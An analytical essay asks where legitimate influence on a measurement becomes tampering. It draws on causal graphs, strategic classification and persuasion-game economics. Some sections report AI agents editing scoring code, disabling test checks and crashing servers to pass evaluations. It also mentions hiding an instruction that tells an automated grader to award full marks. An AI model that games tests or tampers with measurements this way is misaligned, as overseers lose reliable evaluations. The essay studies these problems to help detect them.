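# Where legitimate influence on a measurement ends and tampering begins

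## The question, two running examples and the terms

To measure something is to interact with part of the world in order to represent some feature of it, such as the length of a rod or a pupil's grasp of algebra. Most philosophers accept this, though they disagree about how to define measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. People who stand to gain or lose from a measurement, such as a mark that determines who gets a university place or a sensor reading that sets off an alarm, can try to change the result. A student who wants a better mark can study harder, write more legibly, flatter the examiner, or break into the office and change the recorded mark. Tampering is illegitimate influence on the measuring itself, but it is hard to say what makes the influence illegitimate.

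The problem is old in examinations and engineering. AI safety researchers took it up because developers train many AI systems with a reward, a number that depends on some measurement of what the system did. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that number. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) worry about an AI system that subverts several measurements at once, so that it appears to have achieved a good outcome when it has not. In one of their examples, a model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and it forces the tests to pass instead of writing code that works.

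### Two series of cases

Suppose that a camera points at a shelf in a closed room, and a program reports from the image whether a certain object stands in its place. An agent, human or machine, wants the report to come out as "in place". It has at least five ways to go about this:

1. Put the object there.
2. Switch on the room light, so that the camera registers whatever is on the shelf.
3. Look first, and light the scene only when that helps. If the object is missing, the agent leaves the room dark, and the program returns no verdict instead of "missing".
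4. Hold a photograph of the object before the lens.
5. Edit the stored image.

Now suppose that someone submits a mathematical proof to a grader, who gives a mark for how good the proof is. The author can raise the mark in a similar range of ways:

1. Write a better proof, say by closing a gap in the argument.
2. Explain the same proof more clearly.
3. Present the same proof in a longer and more confident text.
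4. Hide an instruction in the text that tells an automated grader to award full marks.
5. Alter the recorded mark.

The cases at the ends of each series are easy to judge, since everyone accepts putting the object on the shelf or proving the theorem properly and rejects editing the image or forging the mark. Selective lighting and a confident tone fall in between and are harder to judge. Selective lighting never produces a false image, yet someone who reviews a month of these images will find successes and blanks but no failures. An author who has checked every line has good reason to sound confident, and a grader may sensibly take that as a sign of care, but the same tone can lead a tired reader to accept a weak argument.

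Most examples in the literature fall near the tampering end of the range. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post on catching such behaviour in AI systems, lists replacing a camera feed with made-up data, disabling tests and threatening annotators (the people who label the data). Roger and colleagues built a small software version of the camera case, in which a Python list represents a vault containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few lines of code, and three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In a "real positive", all three are positive and the diamond is there. In one "fake positive", all three are also positive, but the robber has swapped the diamond for a rock of equal hardness and the protector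 has overwritten the code for the shine and description measurements.

In the intermediate cases, the diamond is safe and all three measurements agree, but at least one of them would have come out positive without the diamond. Roger and colleagues kept these cases in the training data, where by their count they made up half of what the generator produced, and dropped them from the validation set. They did so because a diamond detector and a tampering detector would disagree about these cases, and either detector could be used to remove the incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the benchmark's test leaves open whether a true reading can be a tampered one.

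### Target, reading and measuring channel

The *target* is the feature of the world that people set up the measurement to report, here whether the object is in place or how good the proof is. The *reading* is the measurement's output, here the program's verdict or the mark. Metrology, the science of measurement, calls the target the *measurand*. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's international vocabulary, defines it as the "quantity intended to be measured".

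Whether an influence disturbs a measurement or changes its target depends on how exactly people specify the target. The JCGM defines an *influence quantity* as one that does not affect the quantity being measured but alters how the instrument's indication relates to the result. When a micrometer measures the length of a rod, for example, the micrometer's temperature is an influence quantity. The rod's temperature is not, because it can enter into the definition of the length, so warming the rod may change the quantity being measured. The same distinction applies to the proof. If the grader marks exposition as well as mathematics, a clearer explanation is better work. In the series above, the mark is for the proof alone, so clarity falls outside the target.

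The *measuring channel* is everything that lies causally between the target and the reading. For the camera it comprises the light that travels from the shelf, the lens, the sensor, the image file and the program. For the proof it comprises the text, the grader's judgement and the register. *RECLAIM* (2026), a paper on inferring causes from noisy data, uses nearly the same term in a compact form: each measured variable is a function of the underlying variables and of outside factors, and that function is the "measurement channel". In the same spirit one can write

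$$R = g(T, C),$$

where $R$ is the reading, $T$ the target and $C$ the state of the channel, including the lighting, the wording and the grader's mood. A reading can go up because $T$ changed or because $C$ did. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, make this point about AI agents that build machine-learning models and can edit the code that scores them: a higher score may come from a better model or from a compromised measurement.

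The measurement channel includes more than the instrument, so an agent can interfere with the channel without altering the instrument. If the agent holds a photograph in front of a camera pointed at a shelf, the camera still works and shows whatever is in front of it, but the image now depends on the photograph instead of what is on the shelf. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that one has to look at how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task, because its relation to the full state of the world may not have changed.

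### The cases as causal graphs

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between them, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A *causal path* is a chain of such arrows that all point the same way. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this a directed path.) The camera needs six variables. *Object*, *Light* and *Photograph* each have an arrow into *View*, which is what reaches the lens. *View* has an arrow into *Image*, the stored file, and *Image* has one into *Reading*. The path that the measurement relies on is

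$$\textit{Object} \to \textit{View} \to \textit{Image} \to \textit{Reading}.$$

The arrows represent the following rules. The view is dark if the light is off. Otherwise, it shows the object if the object or a photograph of it is in front of the lens, and an empty shelf if neither is. The image copies the view, and the program uses the image to output "in place", "missing" or no verdict.

An arrow means that changing the first variable affects the second in at least one setting of the other variables. The graph includes an arrow from *Object* to *View* because moving the object changes the view when the lamp is on and there is no photograph, even though it changes nothing downstream when the lamp is off. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams only to rule influences out. If no causal path leads from an action to the reward, the action cannot affect the reward, but a path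 shows only that it might.

To *intervene* on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, while all the other rules stay the same. In a causal diagram, this means erasing the arrows that point into that variable. The Encyclopedia's example is a gas grill whose flame normally depends on the gas level and the igniter. Someone who pours in kerosene and drops a match sets the flame regardless of both. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level, because the effects of an intervention travel only forward along the arrows.

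In the graph, putting the object on the shelf sets *Object*, and switching on the lamp sets *Light*. Selective lighting adds an arrow from *Object* to *Light*, because the agent makes the lamp depend on what it found on the shelf. Using the photograph sets *Photograph*. Editing the file sets *Image* directly, so the view no longer determines what the file contains. Everitt and colleagues trace a path like the photograph's for a simulated agent that earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its own field of vision, which they liken to taping little pictures to a camera lens. The path runs from the action to how the world appears in the observation, then to the observation itself, and then to the reward.

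The grader's graph is shorter. *Proof* and *Wording* both have arrows into *Text*, which leads to *Judgement* and then to *Mark*. Closing a gap changes *Proof*. The clear explanation, the confident tone and the hidden instruction all change *Wording*, and the forger sets *Mark*. Nobody can redraw this graph so that the author has no influence on the grader. As Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a human has to observe the behaviour before evaluating it, so the evaluator is always on a path from behaviour to feedback.

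Both drawings depend on which variables we choose. An arrow is direct only relative to the variables in the graph, and we could describe the same events in more detail by adding "what the grader understood" between *Text* and *Judgement*.

### Why "do not touch the channel" is the wrong rule

A rule that lets agents change the target as they please but forbids them to act on the channel does not separate legitimate influence from tampering. It gets the ends of both series right, but cases 2 to 5 all act on the channel, so it forbids the room light along with the photograph, and the clear explanation along with the forged mark.

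In the grader example, an author could not even follow the rule. A proof has to be worded somehow, and every wording affects the grader's judgement.

One could follow the rule of leaving the channel alone in the camera example, but the measurement would be useless. The rule assumes that the channel works well if nobody touches it. The post on weak-to-strong generalization explicitly assumes that, without tampering, the measurements are enough to understand the situation. A camera in a dark room does not meet that assumption. Engineers don't treat the channel as untouchable either. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), from an online dictionary of electrical engineering, notes that influence quantities can come from the measured system, the equipment or the surroundings, and that one must know whether they lie within a specified range before assigning a result. For example, a technician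 who lets a warm micrometer cool acts on the channel and improves the measurement.

The rule has some merit where nobody needs the agent's help with the measuring. Atinafu and Cohen had two open language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, work on three machine-learning tasks with a prompt that asked for a better score and did not mention tampering. In half of the episodes, the agent tried to change the scoring code or what it reported. When the researchers computed the score from a clean copy outside the agent's reach, successful tampering fell to zero, and the median run took roughly 25 to 31% longer. The figure of half may overstate deliberate tampering, because Atinafu and Cohen count any patch to the evaluation script as an attempt, which would include a harmless repair, and an edit by a model as weak as TinyLlama need not reflect a plan. In a separate run of scripted attacks, the safeguard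 stopped every change to the scorer from affecting the score, but in every episode the attacker still accessed the held-out test data during training. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption of the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

Official tests have also had overbroad bans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, ran a test in which a model had to attack a server through one particular software vulnerability. The old instructions restricted the model to the files and information provided. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the evaluators rewrote them because human researchers would often download the software's source code and inspect it, so a model that did the same was working realistically. The new rule permits the source code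 but still bans published analyses and ready-made attacks. The old restriction concerned information more than measuring equipment, but like the rule about the channel, it excluded legitimate work along with the cheating.

### What depends on the answer

In training, the line decides which behaviour earns reward. In a mild case from Ward and colleagues, a human rater approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points, and the system learns to write credible-sounding summaries. They call it *reward hacking* when a system optimises its objective without doing the intended task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, describes a more drastic case in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Suppose developers select actions by how good the predicted outcome looks, and cannot tell good outcomes from corrupted measurements. If corrupting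 the sensors is easier than reaching the goal, they may select actions that corrupt the sensors. Hardening the sensors step by step could then produce systems that behave well for a long time and fail abruptly. This is an argument rather than an observation, and it depends on corruption being easier than reaching the goal.

What trainers should penalise depends on the same line. If they penalised everything that influences the grader, they would teach a system to explain itself badly, because clear explanations influence the grader too. But a system could still benefit from the hidden instruction if they penalised only forged marks.

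It also determines which scores people should believe. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement's validity. They searched CAISI's own logs and found that in 4.8% of those from the vulnerability test, a model succeeded by crashing the server with a generic attack instead of using the vulnerability. In 0.2% of the logs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, a model succeeded by switching off checks in the tests. Both figures are lower bounds and would change if the evaluators counted cheating differently.

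### Four candidate criteria

Four proposals try to separate the light from the photograph and the clear explanation from the hidden instruction:

- **Change in the target.** An influence is legitimate if it raises the reading by changing the very thing that the measurement is about.
- **Dependence on the facts.** An influence is legitimate if the reading would still have come out differently had the target been different.
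- **Normal mechanism.** An influence is legitimate if the reading came about in the way in which such readings normally come about.
- **Intended paths.** An influence is legitimate if it travels only along causal paths by which those who set up the measurement meant the agent to move the reading.

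## Did the thing being measured change?

The simplest of the four criteria comes from *strategic classification*, the study of how people adapt to a known scoring rule. A lender or university announces how it will score applicants, and the applicants then change whatever the rule measures, if the gain is worth the effort or expense. Early researchers treated every such change as an attack and looked for rules that would withstand it. Later researchers pointed out that some applicants respond by becoming more reliable borrowers or better students, which is what the lender or university wants.

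Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two responses by their effects. A response is *improvement* if it changes both the score and the quality that the score is about. It is *gaming* if it changes the score and leaves the quality as it was. In other words, improvement moves the reading by moving the target, and gaming moves the reading alone. (Everitt and colleagues use "gaming" differently, for exploiting a badly specified reward.)

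### The definition and an example

The formal version has one part for what people choose to do and another for what their choice does to the target. Each person starts with features $x$, the facts about them that may enter the score, and the rule $f$ turns features into a score. The person picks the change $a$ that maximises

$$f(x + a) - c(a; x),$$

where $c$ is what the change costs. Call the chosen change $a^*$. Miller and colleagues then ask a counterfactual question: given the features that this person started with, what would the target have been if she had made the change? The average answer, less the average target without any change, is the improvement that the rule induces:

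$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[T_{X := x + a^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}[T].$$

If $I(f)$ is positive, they say that the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise they say that it incentivises gaming.

One example is a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing builds skill, a rule that rewards contributions makes applicants better programmers. If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, extra contributions don't make an applicant more skilled. The company could see the same correlation between contributions and skill in either case.

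Suppose a student needs 60 points to pass an exam and would score 50 today, which is also her true level of mastery. An hour of study raises both her mastery and her score by two points, while an hour of memorising leaked answers raises only her score, by five points. She can therefore pass by studying for five hours or memorising for two. The examiner sees a score of 60 either way, but her mastery rises to 60 if she studies and stays at 50 if she memorises. If she dislikes an hour of either equally, she will memorise because it takes less time.

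Because $I(f)$ is an average, it can hide gaming by some of the people measured. If half the class has no access to the leak and studies while the other half cheats, the average improvement is five points, so the exam counts as incentivising improvement. Miller and colleagues also give a version for individuals, which avoids this problem. More strangely, a rule that nobody responds to counts as incentivising gaming, because $I(f)$ is then zero.

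### Rewarding a symptom

You can't tell whether a rule invites gaming just by checking whether it rewards causes of the target or mere symptoms. The exam score is a symptom of mastery, not a cause, yet once the examiner replaces the leaked questions, the only way to get a better score is to learn more. Miller and colleagues make the same point with a small model in which the rule uses only a symptom. People still improve, provided that changing the cause and symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone.

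Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, reach this result without that condition on costs, because they let the effects of a change flow on to everything downstream. Their example is admission to a doctoral programme. The committee cares about research ability, which it cannot observe yet, and relies on recommendation letters and early papers, both of which are effects of that ability. A simple version has a chain of three variables:

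$$\textit{Courses} \to \textit{Ability} \to \textit{Letters}.$$

Suppose a unit of effort on courses raises an applicant's ability by one unit, and a unit of ability improves the letters by three. The applicant can also work on the letter-writers directly, and a unit of that effort improves the letters by one. Let $a_1$ be the effort on courses and $a_2$ the effort on the letter-writers, with a budget of $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 10$. If the committee rewards only the letters, the applicant maximises $3a_1 + a_2$ by choosing $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$. The letters improve by ten units, nine of them because the applicant became a better researcher. If a unit of ability improved the letters by only a third of a unit, the best choice would be $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 3$. So a symptom can be a good thing to reward if it is closely tied to the target and hard to change in any other way.

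### Why designers need to know what causes what

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that produce improvement must already have solved a problem of causal inference. Suppose you know that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which one affects the other. Suppose also that you have a machine that takes any target, along with how hard each feature is to change, and returns a rule that incentivises improvement or reports that no such rule exists. You name skill as the target and specify that applicants can directly change only their contributions. If the machine returns a rule, contributions must affect skill; otherwise, skill affects contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which observational data cannot in general supply.

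The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This fails, for example, when the target equals a feature multiplied by a random number that averages zero. The two are related, but no change to the feature raises the average target. Miller and colleagues show that the assumption holds in a broad family of models, where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

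They add that theirs is not an impossibility result, since an organisation can run experiments to find out what causes what. But they consider an incentive scheme designed without any causal reasoning unlikely to succeed. For instance, they cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality isn't a way to raise productivity, though it sounds like one.

In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, a short account of their *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the evaluator already knows which kinds of effort are worth having. They characterise exactly when some rule can induce people to invest that effort, and show that if any "reasonable" rule can do it, a linear rule (a weighted sum of what the evaluator observes) can too.

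Weighting can make study the better strategy in the leaked exam example, but only in some cases. Suppose the examiner adds an oral exam, in which an hour of study is again worth two points and the leaked answers are worth nothing. If the oral counts $w$ times as much as the written paper, an hour of study earns $2 + 2w$ points and an hour of memorising earns five, so study earns more when $w$ exceeds 1.5. But if the oral questions leak as well, and memorising beats study on both papers, no choice of weights will help, because a student could match or beat any result of studying by memorising for less time. The examiner then has to change what the exam tests.

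All this assumes that people understand the rule they face. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who may not fully know the causal graph or the rule. A student who doesn't know how much the oral counts may keep memorising even if the examiner chose the weights well.

### Learning the causes from the responses

An evaluator who doesn't know what causes an outcome can try to learn it from how people adapt. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university whose records show that school grades and the make of car the parents arrive in on visiting day both predict a student's success. Suppose that grades reflect something that causes success and the car does not. If the admissions formula rewards expensive cars, families will rent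 them. The car then stops predicting success, and the university gives it less weight the next time it fits the formula. If the formula rewards grades instead, applicants work harder at school and do better at university, which confirms the weight on grades.

In Bechavod and colleagues' model, the evaluator posts a weighted sum of features, and each person spends a limited budget on the one feature that raises their score most for its cost. The evaluator observes the resulting targets, refits the weights by least squares to all the data so far, and posts the new formula. Bechavod and colleagues prove that the weights approach the true causal effects once enough people have responded, as long as the evaluator breaks ties between equally good fits in a suitable way. They assume that changing one feature can affect the target but no other feature. Yan and colleagues allow arbitrary causal graphs,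 and for some kinds of cost they recover a graph of $n$ variables in $n$ rounds. They assume that the evaluator knows which variables are linked and that the applicants know the whole graph.

Despite the title of their paper, Bechavod and colleagues rely on people who really change their features. They say that cheating on an exam would teach the evaluator nothing about causes, because faking a feature never changes the target, even if really changing the feature would. The evaluator must also eventually see the target, as a university does after a few years. If nobody ever enters the closed room to look at the shelf, the camera's owner has nothing to fit the weights to.

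### The two series and a third class

Under this criterion, only putting the object on the shelf and closing the gap in the proof are improvements. Everything else in the two series counts as gaming, including the room light and the clearer explanation, so the criterion gives the wrong answer in the same cases as the rule against touching the channel.

This matters little for Miller and colleagues' purpose. They ask which rules leave people better at the thing in question, and a rule that makes every applicant buy a lamp does not. But the difficulty already arises in their hiring example, where some applicants respond to the screening by polishing their résumés. Suppose a skilled programmer adds her best project, which her old résumé left out. Her score goes up while her skill stays the same, so by the definition she has gamed the company, even though the company would want to know about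 the project. Her case isn't unusual. Bechavod and colleagues cite research showing that rules made harder to game force even qualified people to spend effort on the features those rules measure to be accepted.

So the division needs a third class, *clarification*, which is influence that makes the target easier to see without changing it. Examples are the room light, the clearer explanation and the honest addition to the résumé. Clarification and tampering both act on the channel, so checking whether the target changed can't tell them apart. A correct reading doesn't rule out tampering either, because a photograph of the object also gives the right answer when the object happens to be there.

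The criterion can also be too lenient. If the student studies for one hour and memorises for two, her score rises by twelve points and her mastery by two. Both have changed, so her whole response counts as improvement. So does the response of an author who closes one small gap and then forges the mark. Avoiding this would require asking how much of the rise came through the target, which for the student is two points out of twelve.

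The definition is harsh, however, on people who try and fail. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models applicants who work hard to qualify and succeed only with some probability. Those who fail end up with slightly better features but remain unqualified. Their scores may rise while the target does not change, so the definition counts them as gamers, even though they did what an admissions office would want. A test that looks only at results cannot distinguish them from applicants who cheat.

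Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the words "gaming" and "improvement" often carry a moral judgement, usually the system operator's, that gaming is bad. They cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule used to make decisions about them. Whether mastery rose is a question of fact, but whether the student did anything wrong also depends on what she was entitled to do. People can agree that mastery rose, or that it didn't, and still disagree about what she was entitled to do, as they do over test preparation.

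### One feature that moves for two reasons

Much of the later work applies the distinction to features instead of acts. It counts a change to a causal feature, meaning one that affects the target, as improvement, and a change to a non-causal feature as gaming. Xie and colleagues object that people can seldom set an observed feature directly, and instead change something the evaluator doesn't see that affects the feature. For example, a student can raise an exam score by working hard or by hiring an impostor to sit the exam. Both affect the score, but only hard work affects the target. Xie and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes meaningless to ask whether the score is causal.

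This is a good objection to sorting features, but it does not refute the original definition. Once the graph includes the hidden variables, hard work intervenes on one of them and the impostor on the other, so the definition still classifies both correctly. However, the examiner can no longer apply it from the scores alone.

Xie and colleagues respond by sorting actions instead of features. In their model, each unqualified applicant either manipulates, by borrowing the features of someone qualified, or tries to improve. The evaluator catches a manipulator with some probability and sets the pass mark anticipating both responses. In a simulation built on US credit scores, the predicted chance that an unqualified applicant would manipulate was 33% in one group and 51% in another when the evaluator ignored strategic behaviour. It fell to 14% and about 16% when the evaluator put extra weight on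 the benefit from successful improvement. They chose the distribution of costs themselves, so these figures describe the model and not the conduct of real borrowers. The model also assumes the distinction between manipulation and improvement, because it labels each act as one or the other from the start.

### When nobody can say which features are causal

An evaluator who is content to sort features may still not know how. Podimata's survey of machine learning that takes people's incentives into account lists telling gaming from improvement as one of the field's key challenges. Two papers from 2026 deal with this problem in opposite ways.

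In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed partition of features requires knowledge that evaluators often lack, so they drop it. They assume instead that the relation between features and outcomes in the original data still holds after people change their features. Suppose that 40% of people with one set of features are qualified, and 70% of people with a somewhat better set. Someone who moves from the first set to the second then has a 70% chance of being qualified. If that person was unqualified before the move, the chance that they have become qualified is 50%, since $(0.7 - 0.4)/(1 - 0.4) = 0.5$. People who move and remain unqualified count as manipulators.

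On a dataset of American incomes, 2,640 people changed their features in response to the rule this method learned, and 2,310 of them went from unqualified to qualified. Under a standard classifier, 4,091 people responded and 1,330 became qualified. But Shrivastava and colleagues simulated both the responses and the outcomes, and they drew the outcomes according to the assumption at issue.

That assumption fails for the leaked exam. If nine in ten past students with a score of 80 had mastered the subject, the model gives a student who scored 80 by memorising answers a 90% chance of having mastered it too. Miller and colleagues had already written that earlier papers positing a function from features to true quality adopt the "strongest possible causal model", in which the features fully determine the target. Shrivastava and colleagues use a similar but probabilistic model, so they avoid the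 partition by treating the features, taken together, as causes. They say that this suits skills and substantive credentials better than mere signals, and they leave causal models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

They advise evaluators who cannot estimate how outcomes depend on features to assume gaming. In their model, the best rule for a world in which every response is gaming makes no more errors than the best rule for a world in which nobody responds. The result compares only those two rules, and its proof depends on the same assumption about features and outcomes.

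Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, keep the partition and ask what an evaluator gains from it. In their example, income affects whether a borrower repays, while education predicts repayment only because social background influences both. They prove that a rule using only causal features can classify everyone correctly after people have adapted to it. Such a rule sets a standard high enough that borrowers who might not repay raise their incomes until repayment is certain. If the rule also rewarded education, some borrowers would put their effort into education instead and win loans they could not repay. The proof requires that people can make a large enough change and that enough income makes repayment certain whatever the borrower's background. When conditions like these fail, an evaluator who ignores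 the non-causal features loses useful information.

Using only features that cause the target is too limiting for most measurements, because an instrument normally works by registering an effect of its target. A camera's image does not put the object on the shelf, and the text of a proof does not make the theorem follow. A camera restricted to causal features would have to disregard its own image and measure whatever tends to get objects onto shelves.

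## Does the reading still depend on the facts?

A camera is useful because its image varies with what is on the shelf. Switching on the room light strengthens that connection and holding a photograph up to the lens breaks it, although neither act moves the object. So perhaps we should judge an influence by how it affects the connection between target and reading. We can do this statistically, by checking how well the readings track the target over many cases, or counterfactually, by asking what a single reading would have been if the facts had been different.

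### Accuracy and mutual information

On the statistical version, an influence is legitimate if it does not make the reading less informative about the target. One measure of this is *accuracy*, the probability that the reading is correct. Another is *mutual information*, the amount by which the reading reduces an observer's uncertainty about the target. Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability $p$, the entropy is

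$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is one bit when $p$ is one half and zero when the answer is certain. If $H(T)$ is the entropy of the target before the observer gets the reading, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average entropy that remains afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{MI}(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Accuracy and mutual information can disagree. If someone swaps the words "present" and "absent" in the output of a perfect camera, its accuracy drops to zero, but the mutual information does not change, because anyone who knows about the swap can swap them back. Accuracy can also make a useless reading look good. If the object is there 95% of the time, a photograph of the object taped over the lens gives a reading that is right 95% of the time but carries no information.

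We can compare the ways of lighting the room by assuming that the object is there half the time and that the program must now always answer "present" or "absent", where before it returned no verdict in the dark. In a dark room, it has little information on which to base its answer.

| What the agent does | "Present" if the object is there | "Present" if it is missing | Accuracy | Mutual information | Share of "present" reports |
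|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the room dark | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.03 bits | 50% |
| Lights the room every time | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.71 bits | 50% |
| Lights it only if the object is there | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.775 | 0.28 bits | 67.5% |
| Holds up a photograph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 bits | 100% |

For selective lighting, the accuracy is the average of 0.95 and 0.60, the chances of a correct report when the object is there and when it is missing. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also compute it as the entropy of the report minus the entropy that remains once we know the state of the shelf:

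$$h(0.675) - \tfrac12 h(0.95) - \tfrac12 h(0.4) \approx 0.910 - 0.143 - 0.486 = 0.281.$$

The room light and the photograph give the expected results. Selective lighting is awkward because it scores better than darkness on both measures but still biases the record. In a thousand readings taken in the dark, the program wrongly reports "present" about 200 times and "absent" about 200 times, so the errors cancel and the total number of "present" reports is right. Selective lighting cuts the wrong "absent" reports to 25 but leaves the wrong "present" reports at 200. Each reading is now more likely to be correct, but anyone who counts the readings will conclude that the object was there two-thirds of the time.

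A stricter rule would require that an influence not make the reading less accurate, whether the object is there or missing. This doesn't help, because selective lighting passes. It raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.95 in one case and leaves it at 0.60 in the other.

The verdict also depends on what we compare the influence with. If the light is normally on and the agent switches it off whenever the object is missing, the probabilities are the same as in selective lighting, but now the agent has lowered the accuracy from 0.95 to 0.775. If we instead compared every influence with the most informative thing the agent could have done, selective lighting would count as tampering in either room, but so would an honest author's explanation that was merely less clear than it could have been.

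### When the observer knows the selection rule

The mutual information in the table measures how much someone who knows the probabilities can learn from a reading. An owner who wrongly believes the room is always lit will treat a "present" report as 95% certain, but under selective lighting the report is right in 475 cases out of 675, about 70%.

An owner who knows about the selective lighting can correct for the bias. If the object is there a fraction $q$ of the time, the share of "present" reports is $0.4 + 0.55q$, so she can infer from a share of 67.5% that $q$ is one half. But each individual reading still provides only 0.28 bits of information instead of 0.71.

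Knowing the rule helps the owner even more with the original program, which gave no verdict in the dark. If the agent lights the room only when the object is there, a blank means the object is missing. As long as the camera never errs in good light, an owner who knows the rule can always tell whether the object is on the shelf, while one who doesn't may blame the blanks on a faulty lamp.

Economists study the same situation in markets. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) deals with *persuasion games*, in which sellers influence buyers by giving them verifiable information, and may withhold some of it. A standard argument shows why withholding can fail. Suppose applicants to a college have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can show or hide her score. If everyone above 50 shows her score, those who hide average 25, and the college will rate them at 25. Anyone between 25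 and 50 then does better to show her score. That lowers the average of those still hiding, and this continues until only someone with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by showing it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

The argument requires the college to know that every applicant has a score. Suppose instead that half of them never sat the test, and that they are on average as good as the others. Applicants below some score $t$ can then hide among them. Of every hundred applicants, 50 have no score and deserve an average of 50, while $t/2$ are hiding a score and deserve an average of $t/2$. The process stops when an applicant with score $t$ gains nothing by showing it:

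$$\frac{50 \cdot 50 + (t/2)(t/2)}{50 + t/2} = t,$$

which gives a $t$ of about 41. Everyone below that hides, and the college cannot distinguish a score of 5 from no score.

Dessein, Frankel and Kartik show that, under a broad set of conditions, a college cannot gain by making scores optional if it can use them as it likes and commit to a policy. It could instead collect every score and promise to ignore the low ones. The three suggest that one reason a college might still make scores optional is that students may not trust such promises.

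Selection can even help an observer who knows about it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, examined whether an evaluator learns more or less from the best results in a large sample than from the same number of random ones. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of a candidate who may choose her favourite exam questions from a larger batch. Suppose that a candidate's result on any question is her ability plus normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that she shows the examiner her best result out of ten. On average, that result will be about 15 points above her ability, and an examiner who takes it for a random one will overrate her by that much. But the best of ten has a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so an examiner who knows it is the best of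 ten can subtract the 15 points and get a better estimate than a random result would have given.

The 2017 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* shows that sample selection that the evaluator anticipates makes results more informative for some noise distributions, including the normal distribution, and less informative for others.

It also depends on observers making the correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant played a researcher who could select the sample and another played an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. So it would be unwise to excuse selective lighting because a clever enough owner could see through it.

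### When some people can game more than others

The examiner's correction fails if some candidates choose from ten results and others from two, and she cannot tell which. The best of two results averages only about 6 points above a candidate's ability, so she no longer knows how much to subtract.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) develops a general theory of this problem. In the model, each person has a *natural action*, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a *gaming ability*, which is how easily she can go beyond it. Observers want to know her natural action but see only the action she takes. As her incentive to impress them grows, that action reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

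Suppose that half the students who sit the leaked exam have a mastery of 50 and the other half 60, and that the leak adds 10 points to the score of anyone who has it. If every student has the leak, the scores are 60 and 70, and an examiner who knows about it can work out each student's mastery exactly, which is one bit of information per score. If a random half of each group has the leak, a score of 50 or 70 still identifies the student's mastery, but half of all students score 60, and the examiner cannot tell which of them have a mastery of 60 and which have a mastery of 50 and saw the answers. The average information per score falls to half a bit because some students have the leak and others don't, not because students memorised answers.

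A simple version in Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows how higher stakes make this worse. A person's observed action is

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma,$$

where $\eta$ is her natural action, $\gamma$ her gaming ability, $m$ how easy the data are to manipulate, and $\beta$ how strongly the decision about her depends on $x$. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are uncorrelated and vary equally, the share of the variation in $x$ that reflects $\eta$ is $1/(1 + m^2\beta^2)$. This is all of it when nothing depends on the data, half when $m\beta = 1$ and a fifth when $m\beta = 2$. For the same reason, showing a score to new observers can harm those who already use it, because people then have more reason to game it.

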